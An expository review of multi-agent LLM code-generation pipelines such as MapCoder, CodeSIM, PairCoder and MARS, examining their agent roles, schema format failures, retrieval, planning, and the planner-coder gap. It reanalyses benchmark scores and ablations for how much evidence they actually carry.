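# Reliability of Multi-Agent Code-Generation Pipelines: Role Division, Output-Format Failures and End-to-End Accuracy

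## What a multi-agent coding pipeline is and how it is scored

Code generation is the task of turning a written description of a problem into a working program. In direct prompting, the user sends a large language model the problem statement, usually with a few examples of input and expected output, and the model writes a program in one call. Nearly every study in the field uses this method as the baseline. *MapCoder* (Islam, Ali and Parvez, 2024) reports that it uses an average of about 640 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem.

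Direct prompting submits the model's program without reviewing or running it, so a wrong choice of algorithm goes uncorrected. A multi-agent pipeline divides the task into stages and gives each stage to its own agent, which is one or more calls to a language model with its own prompt and role. This division is called role decomposition. The agents are less independent than the word suggests, because in most of these systems a single model, the backbone, plays every role, and the agents differ only in their instructions and the text they receive. Ordinary code extracts the useful part of each agent's reply, inserts it into the next prompt and runs the programs the agents write.

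A literature review, *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering* (2024), describes specialised roles connected by feedback loops as a prominent set-up for code generation. MapCoder is a useful example because its parts are easy to distinguish and later authors build on it. Its four agents follow the steps of a human programmer, who recalls a similar problem, makes a plan, writes the code and debugs it.

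### One problem through four agents

*MapCoder-Lite* (Lee, Cho and Choi, 2025), which runs MapCoder's four agents on a small model, includes a contest problem that illustrates the steps well. The input holds up to 100,000 queries, each with three whole numbers p, q and b as large as 10^18. For each query, the program must decide whether the fraction p/q has a finite expansion in base b. The problem statement gives six worked cases. In base 10, for example, 6/12 is 0.5, so the answer is "Finite", while 4/3 is 1.333…, so the answer is "Infinite". The solution uses a little number theory. It reduces the fraction to lowest terms, then repeatedly divides the denominator by any factor it shares with b until they share none. The expansion is finite exactly when 1 remains.

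The **retrieval agent** receives the problem statement and instructions to write a few similar but distinct problems, each with a description, a solution in code, and a plan worked out after the code. These solved problems, called exemplars, serve as guides. The agent is also instructed to identify the type of algorithm the original problem needs and write a general tutorial on it. Despite the agent's name, the model writes the exemplars itself, including their code, rather than retrieving them from a library. Lee and colleagues describe this stage as choosing from a private corpus, which does not match the original design. In their example, the agent names number theory and states the key fact about the denominator. Its first exemplar is almost the same as the original problem, although the instructions call for different ones.

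The reply has to follow a schema, a fixed structure that lets a program find each part. MapCoder uses nested XML tags. A root tag encloses everything, a problem tag holds each exemplar's description, code and plan, and an algorithm tag holds the tutorial.

The **planning agent** writes a separate step-by-step plan for the original problem from each exemplar. Its input is the exemplar's problem and plan, the tutorial, the original problem and the worked cases. Islam and colleagues chose this over a single plan based on all the exemplars because some exemplars are poor, and including a poor one can harm the reasoning. Separate plans also provide several approaches to the problem. A second prompt then has the model judge whether its plan is correct, which yields a confidence score.

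The **coding agent** receives the problem and one plan and returns a program, which the pipeline runs on the worked cases. Suppose the plan for the fractions problem is right but the code skips the reduction to lowest terms. On 6/12 in base 10, the program starts from 12, divides out 2 twice, arrives at 3 and prints "Infinite". The expected output is "Finite", so the program fails. Later work uses the term "planner-coder gap" for a coding agent's failure to carry out a correct plan.

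The **debugging agent** then receives the problem, the plan, the faulty program and the log of the failed run, and returns a new version. Islam and colleagues include the plan because human programmers also check their code against what they meant to write. In this example the plan would help, since it contains the step missing from the program.

### The control loop

Each run has two settings, the number of exemplars (k) and the number of debugging attempts per plan (t).

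1. Ask the retrieval agent for k exemplars and the tutorial.
2. For each exemplar, ask the planning agent for a plan and a confidence score.
3. Sort the k plans by confidence, highest first.
4. Give the first plan to the coding agent and run the resulting program on the worked cases. If it passes them all, submit it and stop.
5. If it fails, send it to the debugging agent and run the new version. Repeat up to t times, and submit the first version that passes.
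6. If t attempts bring no success, drop the plan and return to step 4 with the next one.
7. If all k plans fail, submit the last program anyway.

When every plan fails, the run takes one retrieval call, 2k planning calls (a plan and a score for each exemplar), k coding calls and kt debugging calls, for a total of 1 + 3k + kt. The kt term dominates as k and t grow, so Islam and colleagues give the complexity as O(kt). They set k = t = 5 on HumanEval, an easy benchmark, which should allow at most 41 calls, and k = t = 3 elsewhere, which should allow at most 19. But with ChatGPT as the backbone, they report averages of 21 calls per problem on one set of contest problems and 23 on another, both above 19. Either those runs used larger settings or the count includes calls that the published pseudocode leaves out, such as repeats after an unusable reply.

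Across all their runs, the average was 16.7 calls and about 21,000 tokens per problem. Lee and colleagues ran the same pipeline with a 32-billion-parameter open model on 165 contest problems. This took 27.5 hours and 3,095 calls, or roughly ten minutes and 19 calls per problem.

The confidence scores only set the order in which the coding agent tries the plans, so it still tries a low-scoring plan if the others fail. The search ends early only if the code passes the worked cases.

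Other pipelines divide the work differently. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Self-collaboration Code Generation via ChatGPT*, use an analyst, a coder and a tester. The tester is a model that simulates test runs in text without executing the code. Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *MetaGPT*, imitate a software company, with five roles from product manager to quality engineer that pass each other structured documents instead of chatting. *AgentCoder* (2023) has a programmer agent, a test-designer agent and a "test executor agent", which is a plain Python script. In PairCoder, from *A Pair Programming Framework for Code Generation via Multi-Plan Exploration* (2024), a navigator agent proposes several plans, picks one and uses the execution results to guide the next round, while a driver agent writes the code.

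The MapCoder team followed it with CodeSIM, which drops the separate retrieval agent. *CODESIM* (Islam, Ali and Parvez, 2025) describes a planning agent that writes a single exemplar and a plan, traces the plan step by step on a sample input, and revises it if the trace ends in the wrong output. The debugging agent traces faulty code the same way. CodeSIM allows up to d debugging attempts per plan and up to p plans, so its computation grows as O(pd).

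### Sample tests, hidden tests and pass@1

The sample tests are the worked examples in a problem statement. A pipeline may read them and run programs against them as often as its loop allows. The evaluator keeps the hidden tests and runs them only on the pipeline's final program.

Sample tests are few (HumanEval has 2.82 per problem on average), and a program that passes them can still fail on other inputs. For example, a solution to the fractions problem might find the prime factors of q by trying every possible divisor. The largest q in the six worked cases is 36, so the program passes quickly, and MapCoder's loop would submit it. With q near 10^18, the search can take a billion divisions for a single query, and the program runs out of time.

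The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems for which the single submitted program passes every hidden test. If a method solves c of N problems, its pass@1 is 100 × c/N percent. A looser measure, pass@k, accepts a problem as solved when at least one of k submissions is correct. Evaluators often estimate it from a larger sample: they draw n programs for a problem, find that c of them are correct, and compute the chance that a random choice of k programs includes a correct one. Hong and colleagues give the formula as

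pass@k = average over problems of 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the chance that all k choices are wrong. For k = 1 it equals (n−c)/n, and the whole expression reduces to c/n, the plain share of correct programs.

The 1 in pass@1 is the number of programs submitted. With k = t = 3, a MapCoder run can write three first versions and nine repairs but still submit only one program, because the other eleven are run only on the sample tests. Islam and colleagues' rule is fair in that the loop never uses the hidden tests. But pass@1 ignores the amount of computation used, so a single direct prompt is scored on the same scale as a pipeline that writes a dozen programs. Scores also depend partly on chance, since models normally pick each token partly at random. Lee and colleagues avoid this with greedy decoding, which always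 takes the most probable token, so a rerun should give the same program.

### The benchmarks

Each task in a function-level benchmark requires one short function. HumanEval has 164 handwritten tasks, each with a function signature, a description and unit tests, of which Dong and colleagues count 7.7 per task on average. MBPP consists of basic Python tasks with three tests each but no sample tests, which pipelines that debug against samples need. Islam and colleagues therefore took one sample test per problem from an extended version, MBPP-ET, after checking that it was not among the hidden tests. They used 397 MBPP problems, while Dong and colleagues and Hong and colleagues used 427, so MBPP scores from different papers do not always cover the same problems.

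Competition benchmarks require a full program that reads input, prints output and runs fast enough. Problems in APPS come from contest sites such as Codeforces and Kattis. Their statements average 293 words, and each problem has about 21 tests. MapCoder and its successors use a random 150 of these problems. They also use a compact set of 106 problems from xCodeEval, which covers many programming languages, and all 165 problems in the official CodeContests test set.

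| Benchmark | Kind | Problems | One problem, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | function-level | 164 | 0.61 |
| MBPP | function-level | 397 | 0.25 |
| APPS | competition | 150 | 0.67 |
| xCodeEval | competition | 106 | 0.94 |
| CodeContests | competition | 165 | 0.61 |

The MapCoder preprint lists 156 problems for CodeContests, almost certainly a misprint of 165. Its best score there, 28.5%, matches 47 out of 165, and no whole number out of 156 rounds to 28.5%.

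The last column matters when a paper reports a gain, because five points is about five problems on xCodeEval and twenty on MBPP. Scores also depend on which problems happen to be in the set. For a method that solves 30% of all problems of a certain kind, the standard error on a random 106 of them is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 106), or about 4.5 points. For a method that solves 80%, the standard error on 397 problems is 2 points. Two methods tested on the same problems share some of this variation, so the difference between their scores is usually steadier than either score alone, but a lead of two or three contest problems is still very little evidence that one method is better.

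### Format failures and wrong answers

Some runs score zero before any program is tested. The code between the agents parses each reply, and if an agent omits or misplaces a tag, the parser finds nothing to pass on and the run halts. This is a format failure, an output that the pipeline cannot read, whatever the quality of its content. With a wrong answer, the pipeline reads every message and submits a program, but the program fails a hidden test.

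Lee and colleagues show a reply from a 7-billion-parameter model that contains both a wrong answer and a formatting error. The retrieval agent names a sliding-window algorithm for a problem about counting and matching pairs, and it puts a description tag inside the algorithm block, where the schema doesn't allow one. The stray tag would have broken the schema whichever algorithm the agent named, and without that tag the wrong algorithm would have reached the planning agent undetected.

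A problem gets a Pass@1 score of zero whether the code is wrong or an agent's output breaks the schema. A low score can therefore mean that the backbone model cannot solve the problems or that it cannot keep to the schema, and these need very different fixes. For this reason, Lee and colleagues report format failures in a separate column beside accuracy. They leave it blank for direct prompting, which uses only one agent and so has no messages between agents.

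## Retrieval: recalling examples and algorithms

In work on code generation, "retrieval" can mean that the model writes its own examples, as in MapCoder, or that a search program finds the best matches in an outside collection of texts and adds them to the prompt. The first method, called self-retrieval, can produce wrong examples. Searching a corpus of checked solutions avoids that, but can return a correct example that doesn't fit the problem.

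*Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners* (2023) introduced analogical prompting, the first form of self-retrieval. The prompt asks the model to recall three relevant and distinct problems, with worked solutions, before it solves the given one. MapCoder adds the algorithm label and the tutorial. Its prompt suggests brute force, dynamic programming (building an answer from stored answers to smaller versions of the problem), greedy, binary search and a few others. Islam and colleagues say that thinking about the algorithm helps the agent write examples that use similar algorithms. But the schema puts the label last, so the model writes the examples before it names an algorithm.

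Islam and colleagues contrast CodeSIM's single exemplar with MapCoder's "multiple ungrounded exemplars". The word "ungrounded" is fair because MapCoder's published loop never runs an exemplar's code, so a wrong exemplar goes straight to the planning agent. Whether exemplars are correct may matter more than how similar they are to the problem. On reasoning tasks outside programming, *Relevant or Random* (2024) found that correctness mattered most, and that random self-written examples worked as well as relevant ones or better. Examples about biology raised scores on school mathematics problems by 4%.

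On HumanEval without debugging, increasing the number of exemplars from three to five raised MapCoder's pass@1 from 62.8% to 65.9%, a gain of five problems. With five debugging attempts per plan, both settings reached 80.5%. Each exemplar also adds another plan and another program, so the gain without debugging may come as much from the extra attempts as from the extra exemplars.

### How a wrong algorithm label spreads

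A bad exemplar affects only one of MapCoder's plans, but a bad algorithm label or tutorial affects them all, because the retrieval agent writes the label and tutorial once and the pipeline pastes them into every planning prompt. In the prompts Lee and colleagues published, they also appear in the coding and debugging prompts, under the heading "Relevant Algorithm to solve the next problem".

With k = t = 3, 15 of the 19 calls in a full run include the label, all except the retrieval call and the three confidence checks. Dropping a failed plan doesn't remove a wrong label, since the next plan starts from the same tutorial.

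For example, the 7B model labelled the pair-counting problem "Sliding Window". A sliding window follows one unbroken stretch of the input as its two ends move forward. Counting pairs usually requires a tally of the items seen so far, wherever they occur, so a planning agent that followed the tutorial would try to solve a different problem. After further training on a larger model's outputs, the 7B model named the algorithm "Counting and Matching Pairs".

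A poor label does less harm on an easy problem. One training example from Lee and colleagues applies the label "Brute-force" to the task of splitting a word such as "helloWorld" in two, and adds a tutorial on trying every possible solution. The right program scans the word once, and the debugging agent wrote that program despite the label and tutorial.

Lee and colleagues tested how well models name algorithms by comparing their algorithm descriptions for 50 xCodeEval problems with the benchmark's tags. The 7B model named dynamic programming too often and drew on a narrow range of algorithms, while a 32B model's descriptions were closer to the tags. The comparison used cosine similarity, which scores how close two texts are in meaning, so the result shows a general tendency rather than a count of wrong labels. Training the 7B model on its own descriptions also worked less well than training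 it on the 32B model's.

The number of problems the pipeline failed because of the wrong labels is harder to estimate. When Lee and colleagues retrained only the retrieval agent, the pipeline solved 20 of the 106 xCodeEval problems instead of 14. But format failures also fell, from 29 to 12, and that drop alone could account for the six extra problems.

Larger models mislabel problems too, sometimes in the opposite direction. Islam and colleagues examined five dynamic-programming problems from MapCoder's runs and found greedy or brute-force attempts. *code_transformed* (2025) checked whether models' reasoning mentioned the algorithm labels that the contest site Codeforces attaches to its problems, and rated the models' ability to analyse algorithms as low. *AlgoBench* (2026) altered known contest problems so that the original solution no longer worked, and found that the seven models tested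 tended to reuse the old template. Self-retrieval seems especially prone to this error because the model is prompted to recall something familiar before it has worked on the problem.

### MARS: specialists with a textbook

One remedy is to take algorithm knowledge from a reference text. *Multi-Specialist LLM Relay System for Competitive Programming* (Mikhailov, Burtsev and Sagirova, 2026) describes MARS, which replaces the planner, coder and debugger with eleven specialists in topics such as graphs, strings, geometry and dynamic programming. All eleven use the same backbone model. Each has a topic description, a set of tags and access to the matching part of cp-algorithms, an open collection of articles on contest algorithms.

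MARS picks a team for each problem in three steps. First, it retrieves passages that match the problem and each specialist's tags, and prompts every specialist to judge whether the problem falls within its topic. The reply contains two yes-or-no answers, a confidence score and a reason. The prompt includes an instruction to be selective and an example answer in which a graph specialist accepts a shortest-path problem with confidence 0.88. Next, MARS ranks the accepting specialists by confidence, tag overlap and the quality of the retrieved passages, and keeps at most three. Finally, it prompts each remaining specialist to state whether it should go first and which narrow part of the problem it would handle.

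The chosen specialists then take turns working on one shared program. Each writes a draft, sees its results on the worked cases, and repairs it or hands it on. A wrong choice of topic is easier to recover from here than in MapCoder, because a later specialist can rewrite the draft using other passages.

The selection is less strict than the prompt suggests. In 82.4% of runs the team had the maximum of three members, though on average only 1.35 specialists changed the code. The assessments used to choose the team take eleven calls per problem, about two thirds of the full system's average of 16.6. A cut-down version that picks one specialist and has it write one program still uses 12 calls.

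Mikhailov and colleagues tested what the retrieved text contributes by removing it. They ran each variant three times on the 165 CodeContests problems, using Google's open model Gemma 4.

| Variant | Topic specialists | Retrieved text | Pass rate | Average problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MARS | yes | yes | 0.624 ± 0.006 | 103.0 |
| Without retrieval | yes | no | 0.604 ± 0.007 | 99.7 |
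| Generalists, no retrieval | no | no | 0.615 ± 0.013 | 101.5 |

Removing retrieval reduced the number of problems solved by about three. That is more than the variation between runs, so the difference probably isn't due to random sampling. But the runs used greedy decoding (temperature 0), so they should differ little anyway, and the ± figures don't measure how the variants would compare on other problems.

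At best, these figures mean that retrieval changed the outcome on exactly three problems, each time for the better. Even if retrieval made no difference in general, three changes would all go the same way one time in four. The evidence is weaker if retrieval also made MARS fail on problems it solves without retrieval. The result is consistent with a small benefit or none.

The generalist variant drops both the specialist roles and the retrieved text, so its 0.009 deficit against full MARS can't be attributed to either change alone. Mikhailov and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison does not isolate specialisation. A fairer comparison is with the specialists without retrieved text. The generalists solved about two more problems than those specialists, a difference within the noise, so telling an agent that it is a geometry expert had no measurable effect on accuracy in this comparison.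 The published results do not include generalists with retrieved text, which would have shown whether the text helps without the roles.

Retrieval looks more useful where the pipeline has no test feedback. The version with one specialist and one program beat direct prompting by about 8 problems on Gemma 4 and by about 35 on GPT-5.4-mini. That version also adds a specialist prompt and a selection step, so the retrieved text's share of the gain is unknown.

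One possible reason for the small effect in the full system is that models can already apply standard algorithms without retrieval. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) found that models do well on problems that depend on standard techniques, such as graph theory and data structures. They do worse when the solution depends on an observation specific to the problem, which a general article on algorithms is unlikely to contain.

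### When the retrieved text misleads

Other systems search for solved problems instead of textbook articles, and they usually match on wording. *Beyond the Surface* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this goes wrong. One problem asks for the most expensive gift within a budget, given a sorted price list, and binary search solves it. A second asks for a set of gifts with the highest total price within the budget. It reads almost the same as the first, but it is a knapsack problem, which calls for dynamic programming. A third problem, about choosing a power crystal for a spaceship, shares hardly any words with the first but has the same solution.

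Zhang and colleagues trained a search model, SolveRank, to find problems with the same logic even when their stories differ. One language model rewrote contest problems with new settings, another checked that the logic was unchanged, and SolveRank was trained to match the versions. When tested on finding such rewrites, SolveRank's first result was correct 68% of the time, compared with 13% for BM25, a standard method based on shared words. This test favours SolveRank because it was trained on the same kind of rewrites.

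They then gave the retrieved problems and solutions to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and asked it to solve 342 xCodeEval problems. The table converts their percentages into numbers of problems.

| Examples in the prompt | Easy (222) | Medium (84) | Hard (36) | All (342) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 178 | 31 | 5 | 214 |
| Random | 161 | 36 | 4 | 201 |
| BM25 | 166 | 38 | 4 | 208 |
| SolveRank | 171 | 37 | 6 | 214 |

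The better search brought no overall gain, as SolveRank lost seven easy problems and gained six medium ones and one hard one. Zhang and colleagues emphasize the hard tier, where pass@1 rose from 13.89% to 16.67%, but that is a single problem. Random examples gained five medium problems, only one fewer than SolveRank, so having some examples in the prompt may matter more there than having the right ones. With SolveRank's examples, the older GPT-3.5 solved about 16 fewer problems than with no examples.

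One GPT-3.5 failure shows how a retrieved example can mislead. The problem asks how soon a man can reach a point on a line if he can walk or board a tram that runs back and forth. SolveRank returned a problem about polar bears sailing with the wind, which also involves reaching a place as early as possible. GPT-3.5 then ignored the tram's repeated passes and compared only the starting directions. The prompt probably contributed to the error, because it introduces the retrieved examples as sharing the problem's underlying structure, whether or not they do.

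Newer evidence is slightly more favourable. Baggio, Lunardi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving*, searched about 13,000 solved contest problems and gave the model up to three matches with their solutions. They tested six models, all from 2025 or earlier, on the 81 CodeContests problems for which the search found a match. The average pass rate was 17.9% with no examples, 17.28% with random ones and 20.37% with similar ones. Similar examples produced only 12 more solutions than no examples in 486 attempts, even though the test left out problems without a match, so Baggio and colleagues are generous in calling the improvement substantial.

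DeepSeek-R1, the strongest of the six, went from solving 50 problems to 52. Its estimated contest rating rose from 1604 to 2191 on number theory, where one borrowed insight can be enough to solve a problem, and fell by about 200 points each on data structures and combinatorics. Since the net change was two problems, these rating changes must come from very few problems per category.

Studies of other programming tasks also report harm from poorly chosen context. Several concern repository-level code, where the search covers an existing project's files. *MRCoder* (2026) reports that adding more retrieved blocks does not steadily raise pass@1, because irrelevant material is retrieved along with useful material. *Hierarchical Embedding Fusion for Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2026) isolated cases where the retrieved text made the correct answer less likely. In these cases, adding the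 text to the prompt of a 1.5B coding model cut its CodeBLEU score from 18.10 to 14.40. CodeBLEU measures similarity to a reference solution, not whether the code works. *Context-Augmented Code Generation Using Programming Knowledge Graphs* (2026) found indentation and type errors with retrieval that were rare or absent without it.

The last of these works suggests retrieving only when the match looks reliable. *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion* (2026) lists several earlier systems that filter retrieved code or decide case by case whether to retrieve. As a rough estimate of the benefit, GPT-4o would have solved 221 of the 342 problems instead of 214 if the pipeline had used SolveRank's examples only on the medium and hard ones. This assumes the pipeline could tell in advance which problems were easy. MapCoder uses its exemplars on every problem.

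## Planning, and the loss between plan and code

The planning agent describes in ordinary language how to solve the problem. *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines a plan as an ordered list of steps, together with the data structures, the values the program must track, the branches and loops, the edge cases and the form of the output. This definition fits most pipelines. The paper's planning prompt forbids code, pseudocode, alternative solutions and any trace of deliberation.

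A correct plan for the fractions problem described earlier could list only the steps of the solution, leaving the coding agent to decide how to find the common factor of the denominator and the base, and how to read 100,000 queries in time. The program can fail because the plan is wrong or because the code implements a correct plan incorrectly. Pipeline designers have mostly tried to avoid wrong plans, either by having the pipeline write several and choose one or by having it check a plan before writing any code.

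### Choosing among several plans

MapCoder tries its plans in order of confidence score. The model that wrote each plan also scores it, without running any code. Islam and colleagues did not compare this order with a random one, so it is unclear whether the scores help predict which plans will work.

With ChatGPT on HumanEval, removing the planning agent lowered pass@1 from 80.0% to 70.0% when the pipeline included the debugging agent, and from 66.0% to 62.0% when it did not. None of these four figures is a possible score on all 164 tasks, but all of them fit a sample of 50. If the sample was 50, planning accounted for five more solved problems with debugging and two more without.

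*A Pair Programming Framework for Code Generation* (Zhang, Wu and Cheng, 2024) uses a contest problem to show why relying on one plan is risky. The program must find the fewest insertions that leave no number in a sequence larger than its position. In the sequence 1, 3, 4, the second and third numbers each exceed their position by 1. Inserting a 2 after the 1 shifts both along and fixes them, so the answer is 1. One plan from GPT-3.5 adds up the excesses and gets 2, while another takes the largest excess and gets 1. Debugging is unlikely to fix the first plan, because the code implements it correctly and the debugger looks for coding errors.

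PairCoder's navigator agent samples 15 plans. A separate model turns each plan into a vector that represents its meaning, a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into three groups, and the pipeline keeps the most central plan of each group. The navigator picks one of the three, with instructions to put correctness before speed and prefer brute force where it would work. The driver agent writes the code, and the two agents repair it. If a program or its test result repeats an earlier one, the pipeline moves to another plan. It stops after ten programs.

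With GPT-3.5 as the backbone, the variants solved these numbers of problems:

| Variant | HumanEval (164) | CodeContests (165) |
|---|---|---|
| Full PairCoder | 144 | 25 |
| One plan, with repair | 133 | 18 |
| New plan after each failure, no repair | 122 | 16 |

The system solved 11 more problems on HumanEval and seven more on CodeContests when it could change plans. The variant without repair did worst, and Zhang, Wu and Cheng conclude that models struggle to write correct code at the first attempt even from a proper plan. The comparison only weakly supports this, because with three plans and no repair, that variant can try only three programs, while the full system can try ten. It also doesn't show whether the navigator chooses better than a random pick from the three plans.

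### Checking a plan by tracing it

CodeSIM has the model trace its plan on a sample input before writing any code. This takes a second call, and the reply has to end with one of two fixed phrases, accepting the plan or calling for changes. If the plan needs changes, a third call rewrites it, and the pipeline starts coding without tracing the new version.

In a run published by Islam and colleagues, this check misses an error. The HumanEval task is to return "the even digits between a and b" in ascending order. Its three samples give 2, 4, 6, 8 for inputs 2 and 8, the same list for 8 and 2, and an empty list for 10 and 14. The planning agent treats "digits" as "numbers" and plans a loop that collects every even number in the range. It traces the plan on 2 and 8, gets the expected list and accepts the plan. A trace on 10 and 14 would have produced 10, 12, 14 and exposed the mistake.

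The coding agent then implements the plan exactly, and the program fails the third sample. In its notes, the debugging agent wrongly describes the plan as correct and attributes the failure to the translation into code.

The ablation, with GPT-4o on HumanEval, tested the tracing of plans and the similar tracing of faulty code during debugging:

| Plan tracing | Tracing in debugging | pass@1 | Problems solved |
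|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 92.1% | 151 |
| yes | no | 93.3% | 153 |
| no | yes | 93.3% | 153 |
| yes | yes | 95.1% | 156 |

Tracing the plan solved two or three more problems out of 164. Islam and colleagues conclude that both components contribute significantly, but a difference this small could be due to chance. They also did not repeat the ablation on contest problems, where wrong plans are more common.

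In *SolidCoder*, Lee and Huang (2026) argue that models often invent the steps of such traces and so approve faulty work. Their pipeline builds on CodeSIM but relies on running the program rather than tracing it. It also adds a step before planning in which the model lists inputs that could break a naive solution, such as empty or extreme ones. The pipeline then includes this list in the planning prompt.

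Removing this step lowered SolidCoder's score by 23.7 points, which Lee and Huang present as evidence that awareness of edge cases matters most. But SolidCoder beats CodeSIM, which has no such step, by at most 4.3 points across the three models and three benchmarks they tested. Without the step, SolidCoder would score at least 19 points below CodeSIM. The step probably offsets some harm from SolidCoder's other additions, perhaps the tests that the model writes for itself, so the 23.7 points overstate how much it would help an ordinary planning agent.

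### Rewording problems the pipeline had solved

None of these checks covers the step from an accepted plan to a program. Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Bridging the Planner-Coder Gap*, came to study that step by testing whether pipelines still solve reworded problems. In one of their examples, PairCoder writes a correct program for "return the n-th Fibonacci number" but mishandles an edge case when asked to "give back the n-th number in the Fibonacci sequence".

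The study tested three pipelines: PairCoder, MetaGPT and the analyst-coder-tester pipeline from *Self-collaboration Code Generation via ChatGPT*. Each ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, all released by mid-2024. The problems came from HumanEval, MBPP, CodeContests and CoderEval, a set of functions taken from real GitHub projects.

GPT-4o rewrote the problem statements in four ways:

- **Rephrase:** put a sentence into other words.
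- **Insert:** add a sentence at the end, based on what the description already contains.
- **Expand:** split one sentence into two.
- **Condense:** merge two neighbouring sentences into one.

The researchers checked 500 randomly chosen rewrites by hand and judged that 99.2% kept the original meaning.

The test is a search for rewrites that make the pipeline fail. It starts from the problems a pipeline can solve. In each round it picks a problem, applies one of the four operations at random and runs the pipeline ten times on the result. If all ten programs fail, the search records a failure and leaves that problem. Otherwise it computes a score, the fitness function, to decide whether to keep the rewrite and reword it further. The score is the sum of two parts:

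- **Code reward:** (passes on the original − passes on the rewrite) / 10
- **Plan reward:** the average of 1 − cos(original plan, new plan) over the ten runs

Here cos is the cosine similarity of the two plans, which is at most 1. Suppose the pipeline passes nine times out of ten on the original and four out of ten on the rewrite, and the plans have an average similarity of 0.9. The code reward is then 0.5, the plan reward is 0.1 and the total is 0.6.

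The search keeps any rewrite whose total reward is above zero. The plan reward is nearly always positive because plans for differently worded problems almost never match exactly, so the search discards a rewrite only if it clearly helps the pipeline. Rewrites therefore build on one another until one breaks the pipeline or the search drops the problem, which it does after picking it 15 times. The whole search is limited to 10,000 queries.

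Lyu and colleagues report pass@10, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. Their headline drops of 7.9% to 83.3% are relative to the original score. The table gives the range across the nine combinations of pipeline and backbone, and also shows these drops in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Relative drop in pass@10 | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 7.9%–23.4% | 5.9–14.8 |
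| HumanEval | 10.0%–42.2% | 8.5–29.9 |
| CoderEval | 26.9%–76.0% | 11.1–31.7 |
| CodeContests | 16.1%–83.3% | 5.5–13.3 |

The smallest relative drop was for PairCoder with GPT-4o on MBPP, which went from 315 solved problems to 290 out of 427. In the published results, the largest was for MetaGPT with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 on CodeContests, which went from 25 solved problems to 4 out of 165, although the study's text names the self-collaboration pipeline with GPT-3.5. Lyu and colleagues conclude that pipelines are more fragile on longer and harder problems. In percentage points, however, losses on CodeContests are smaller than on HumanEval for most combinations of pipeline and model. The relative drops on CodeContests are large partly because the pipelines initially solved so few of its problems.

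The requirement that all ten attempts fail is meant to rule out bad luck, but the search weakens that protection by testing many rewrites. Suppose a pipeline solves a problem on one attempt in five, whatever the wording, and the attempts are independent. Ten attempts all fail with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Over 15 harmless rewrites, the chance that at least one fails all ten attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.107)¹⁵, or about 82%. The search would then record a robustness failure even though the rewording had no effect. For a problem the pipeline solves half the time, the same chance is 1.5%.

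Many of the recorded losses could therefore be problems that the pipeline solved only occasionally, and hard benchmarks contain more of those. The search may also have tested more rewrites per problem on the small sets. If the budget counts individual pipeline runs, it allows 1,000 rewrites, or about three for each of the 315 MBPP problems that PairCoder had solved with GPT-4o. For the 25 contest problems that MetaGPT had solved, it would allow the full 15 each. Repeating the whole search with the original wording would have shown how much of the drop is due to chance, but the study has no such control.

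Of the three systems, PairCoder had the smallest drops on HumanEval and MBPP with every backbone, which Lyu and colleagues attribute to its choice among several plans. On CoderEval, it had the largest drops with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. CoderEval has no public sample tests, which PairCoder needs for its repairs, so its smaller drops on HumanEval and MBPP may come as much from test feedback as from plan selection.

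### Where the failures arose

Lyu and colleagues then read the plans and programs from 150 randomly chosen failures, a fifth of the total. Two developers built categories from a small pilot sample, then sorted the remaining cases independently and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.88). They judged the plan logically correct in 113 failures (75.3%) and assigned these to the planner-coder gap. Another 23 (15.3%) came from wrong logic in the plan, and 14 (9.3%) were invalid because the requirement was ambiguous.

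They divide the 113 gap failures into five error patterns:

| Pattern | Failures | Share | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core concepts | 37 | 32.7% | The coding agent misunderstands a key term in the plan |
| Condition judgments | 25 | 22.1% | The code lacks a branch that some inputs need |
| Edge cases | 22 | 19.5% | The plan mentions a special case but not its expected result |
| Complex logic | 18 | 15.9% | The code garbles a dense step, such as sorting each row's coordinates by column |
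| Relational phrases | 11 | 9.7% | The code misreads a phrase such as "at least as much as" |

Their example of a core-concept failure is task 26 of HumanEval, which they quote as "remove all duplicates in the input list". The task requires removing every copy of any number that occurs more than once, so the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 becomes 1, 3, 4. The plan repeats the instruction without defining a duplicate. The coding agent follows the more common meaning, keeps one copy of each number and returns 1, 2, 3, 4.

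The plan in this example is correct only for a reader who already knows the intended meaning, so it could just as naturally be called incomplete. HumanEval's own description is clearer because it specifies removing elements that "occur more than once". If the pipeline received the wording that Lyu and colleagues quote, the problem statement was already ambiguous before planning, and a single model without a plan could have made the same mistake.

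A similar doubt applies to task 128, their example of a missing condition. The program has to multiply the sum of the numbers' absolute values by the product of their signs, where the sign of zero is 0. For the list 1, 0, −2 the right answer is 0, but a coding agent that treats the sign of zero as 1 returns −3. The plan gives the general rule but no separate instruction for zero, so the error is a fault of the plan as much as of the code.

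So the 75.3% measures how often a plan was right in outline and the program was still wrong. It doesn't show that the coding agent was at fault in three quarters of the cases, because whether a plan was vague or misread depends on the judge. The two developers agreed so often that they evidently applied the same rule, but a different rule could have moved many cases into the planning category.

Evidence from newer systems suggests that plans often leave out this kind of detail. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compares the plans of three coding agents with validated lists of what a good plan for each task should contain. Claude Code's plans covered 79.7% of the expected information about where to edit, 64.5% about how to make the change and 41.6% about constraints and validation. The corresponding figures were 65.6%,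 49.0% and 37.1% for Codex, and 43.8%, 31.1% and 24.8% for OpenCode. These tasks involve changes to existing projects, so the figures don't carry over directly to contest problems, but the omissions resemble the edge cases and conditions in Lyu and colleagues' list.

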